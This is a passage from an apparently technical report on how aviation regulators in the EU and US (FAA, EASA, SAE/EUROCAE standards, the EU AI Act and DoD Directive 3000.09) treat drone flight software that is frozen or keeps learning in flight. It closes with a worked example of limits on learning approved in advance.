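Engineers normally derive detailed software requirements from what the aircraft has to do, then link each piece of code to a requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that machine learning breaks this link, because nobody can trace the thousands of weights in a neural network to individual requirements. Evidence that the network is safe has to come from the training data and from tests of the finished model, so each update needs new tests. The Zurich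 flight-control systems produce a new version every five to ten seconds, so they would need 360 to 720 rounds of tests an hour.

Software that only estimates the wind in flight, like the disturbance estimators described earlier, can keep its approved design, because the rule for calculating the estimate stays the same. Retraining the estimator or the control policy would change the design.

### Which drones need certification

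The EU sorts drone flights by risk under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947.

| Category | Typical flights | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Drones under 25 kg, within the pilot's sight, no higher than 120 metres and away from crowds | No permission for the flight |
| Specific | Flights outside those limits, such as long inspections beyond the pilot's sight | Usually an authorisation based on a risk assessment; a certified aircraft only at the highest risk levels |
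| Certified | Carrying people, flying large drones over crowds, some dangerous cargo | Certified aircraft and operator |

A drone can't fly in the open category unless a pilot can intervene, so many of the drones in this report would need at least an authorisation. The operator has to apply for a new authorisation after a significant change to the operation or its safety measures. If the authorisation relies on a learned obstacle detector, an update to that detector could count as a significant change.

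In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules lets people fly most drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) within sight and at low altitude without an airworthiness certificate. The pilot must still make sure the drone is safe to fly. Other flights may need a waiver, an exemption or a certified aircraft. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under these rules, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards.

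A research group can therefore test onboard learning on a small drone without asking an authority to approve each set of weights, but the group remains responsible for what the drone does.

### What EASA's guidance covers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. Soudain's *EASA Concept Paper* presents the guidance as a first set of objectives for applicants to use until formal rules exist. The guidance covers models whose parameters stay frozen after approval and excludes those that learn in operation.

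Even frozen models face limits, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. Aviation engineers give each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will at first not accept models at levels A and B if they use supervised learning, which relies on labelled data. It will accept models that use unsupervised learning only at level D. "Supervised" and "unsupervised" describe the training data, not when the training happens. A model trained on unlabelled images and then frozen can fall within the guidance, while one that trains on labelled frames during flight does not.

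Applicants also have to define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is meant to work. For a landing-site detector, these might be daylight, good visibility and no snow. When snow falls, the model's tests no longer cover the conditions, so the operator would have to stop flying or get approval for a version tested in snow.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that moves towards binding requirements. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the framework to individual fields of aviation. An EASA rulemaking document lists drone manufacturers among those affected.

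Drones that fly without close supervision fit poorly into the 2025 proposal, which stops at Level 2. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) defines Level 3 as automation with limited or no human intervention in real time. The proposal's categories also don't settle whether a model may change after approval. EASA's public descriptions of the proposal mention no route for such a model, but they are short and could easily omit one.

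Level 3 appears in the third issue of the guidance, which EASA (2026) released as a draft in June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This learning does not have to continue in service. For example, Saj and colleagues used it to train their drone's policy in simulation, then flew the drone with the policy's parameters fixed.

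EASA expects conditions to change after approval. Its September paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and declining performance. It also lists configuration control, or tracking exactly which version is in use, as part of AI assurance. The methods for satisfying EASA are still unsettled, even for frozen models. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

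### Learned and learning systems in the United States

The FAA calls a model "learned" if it stays fixed in operation and "learning" if it continues to change, a distinction that EASA's categories leave unclear. The FAA's roadmap, first officially released in August 2024 (FAA, 2024), sets out plans and principles but does not approve anything.

A manufacturer may record data in service, train a learned model further and release a new version. Each version must go through safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often the manufacturer can update the model. The FAA wants future methods to match the assurance effort to the risk of the revision, which could make small updates quicker. It also expects the designer to consider the whole range of conditions the aircraft will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the normal programme for monitoring aircraft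 in service has to deal with the problem.

The FAA concludes that "it is not possible to qualify each version" of a learning system. Engineers would have to show that the learning process itself is safe, or build safeguards into the environment where the system operates. New regulations might require active monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA gives this work a lower priority and expected it to stay in early research for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027.

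In runtime assurance, a verified backup controller can take over from a learned one, which might avoid the problem. The FAA plans to research this approach but asks why the backup shouldn't be the main controller if it can guarantee safe performance. For a drone, one answer is that the backup may be able to stop or land safely but not complete the mission.

Learning systems could be approved for small drones sooner than for airliners. The FAA considers small drones ideal for gaining early experience, and suggests that level D, a less demanding level of assurance, may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could cause a small drone to lose control. This makes a first trial more realistic, although changing weights would still be a problem.

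### The industry standard excludes in-flight learning

Authorities often rely on industry standards to define acceptable evidence. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have worked together on machine learning since 2019. Their draft standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic systems.

The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised models trained before use, at assurance levels no higher than C. It presents excluding online learning as a way to limit risk. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so a model that retrained itself after qualification would not fit.

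The committee planned to publish in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from an earlier ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second issue will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. EUROCAE's target for a preliminary study of the gaps in that area is June 2027, so a standard for drones that learn in flight is probably years away.

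### The AI Act and feedback loops

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, permits high-risk systems to keep learning after they enter service. Under Article 15(4), their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

One example would be the drone that records few close views of trees because it always turns away from them. The article does not prescribe a remedy.

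Under Article 10, developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". EASA quotes those words in slides on its 2025 proposal.

However, neither duty applies directly to most drones as aircraft. Article 2(2) and Annex I of the Act leave high-risk AI in unmanned aircraft largely to aviation law, but Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements, which include Articles 10 and 15. The final aviation rules will therefore have to address feedback loops, though they could do so by excluding models that keep learning.

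These duties may also not apply to the small drones that need the least approval. Under the product rules, an AI safety component generally counts as high-risk only if a third party must assess the product. An obstacle detector on a drone that needs no such assessment would fall outside that definition.

The Act can still apply because of a flight's purpose. If police use a drone to identify people remotely by their faces, that use makes the identification software high-risk, whatever aircraft carries it. Article 15(4) would then apply directly once the duties for high-risk systems take effect. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers a targeting model on an armed drone but would not cover the same software on a civilian inspection drone.

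### Testing changes to armed drones

Military drones fall outside EASA's civil rules, and armed forces approve their own aircraft. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not unarmed drones. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, so developers need the 2023 text or any later version.

The directive does not ban learning. After a weapon has completed its initial operational testing, any further change must be verified and tested to ensure that critical safety features still work. Developers must repeat earlier software tests on the new version and look for new operating states, meaning behaviors the earlier version did not have. The directive lists machine learning as one possible cause of a change that requires new testing. A large change in a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment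 can also require another review by senior officials.

An army could meet these requirements with a gated update, but a weapon that retrained itself every few seconds probably could not, unless engineers had already tested every kind of behaviour its learning could produce.

A weapon with a fixed model can also fail when the battlefield changes. *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes how smoke or damage can degrade a military autonomous system's sensor data, how an enemy can falsify the data, and how real battlefields vary more than any sample developers collect. Michel argues that some of the resulting failures are impossible to foresee, even after extensive testing. This weakens the case for relying on a fixed model indefinitely, but a model that keeps learning in flight could also learn from data an enemy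 has falsified.

### Test evidence and changing conditions

The strongest argument for fixed models is that everyone knows which version the test results describe. If a drone keeps learning, the version that caused a crash may no longer be on board when investigators examine it, and two drones that were identical in the morning may behave differently by evening.

People who favour continued learning can reply that test results also become less reliable when conditions change, and that a total ban on updates would leave operators using models they know are out of date.

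None of the rules described here imposes such a ban. They generally allow an operator to replace a fixed model with another after testing. Operators lose only the chance to have the drone adapt in flight to a sudden, lasting change such as a damaged propeller. The evidence from real outdoor flights is too limited to justify giving up known test results for that ability.

### Limits approved in advance

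Authorities could instead approve a defined range of change before the drone enters service. The software could then learn within that range without a new approval each time. Take the throttle model again, with a true *a* of 20 m/s² at full throttle, and suppose the software may learn any value between 15 and 25. With the same controller as before, the share of a speed error left after one correction is

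1 − 0.6 × (true a / learned a)

This gives 20% at the lower limit and 52% at the upper, so errors shrink throughout the range. If a payload lowers the true value to 16, the figures are 36% and 62%. Engineers could test or prove this before the first flight. They would also have to limit how fast *a* may change, because a controller that is stable at every fixed value can still become unstable when the value changes quickly.

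The approach is much harder with many parameters. Zhou and colleagues adjust 76 parameters in flight, and testing every combination of just their highest and lowest values would take 2⁷⁶ (about 8 × 10²²) tests. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover the whole range without testing each combination. For a vision network with millions of weights, limits on individual weights would reveal little about which branches the drone might fail to detect. An authority could instead approve the update procedure, with fixed tests and pass marks for each new version.

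US medical regulators already authorise some changes to AI software in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration which changes it intends to make to a device's AI software, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn, but Article 108 doesn't bring that provision into aviation law, so aircraft manufacturers can't rely on it.

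No aviation authority appears to have accepted a comparable plan for a model that retrains itself in flight. The closest established practice in Europe lets approved design organisations approve minor changes to an aircraft without sending each one to EASA, but people there still classify and approve each change before it is flown. A small drone that adjusts a single thrust value would be an easier first case for an authority than one that retrains a vision model, because engineers can state the value's safe range and the software can reject anything outside it.
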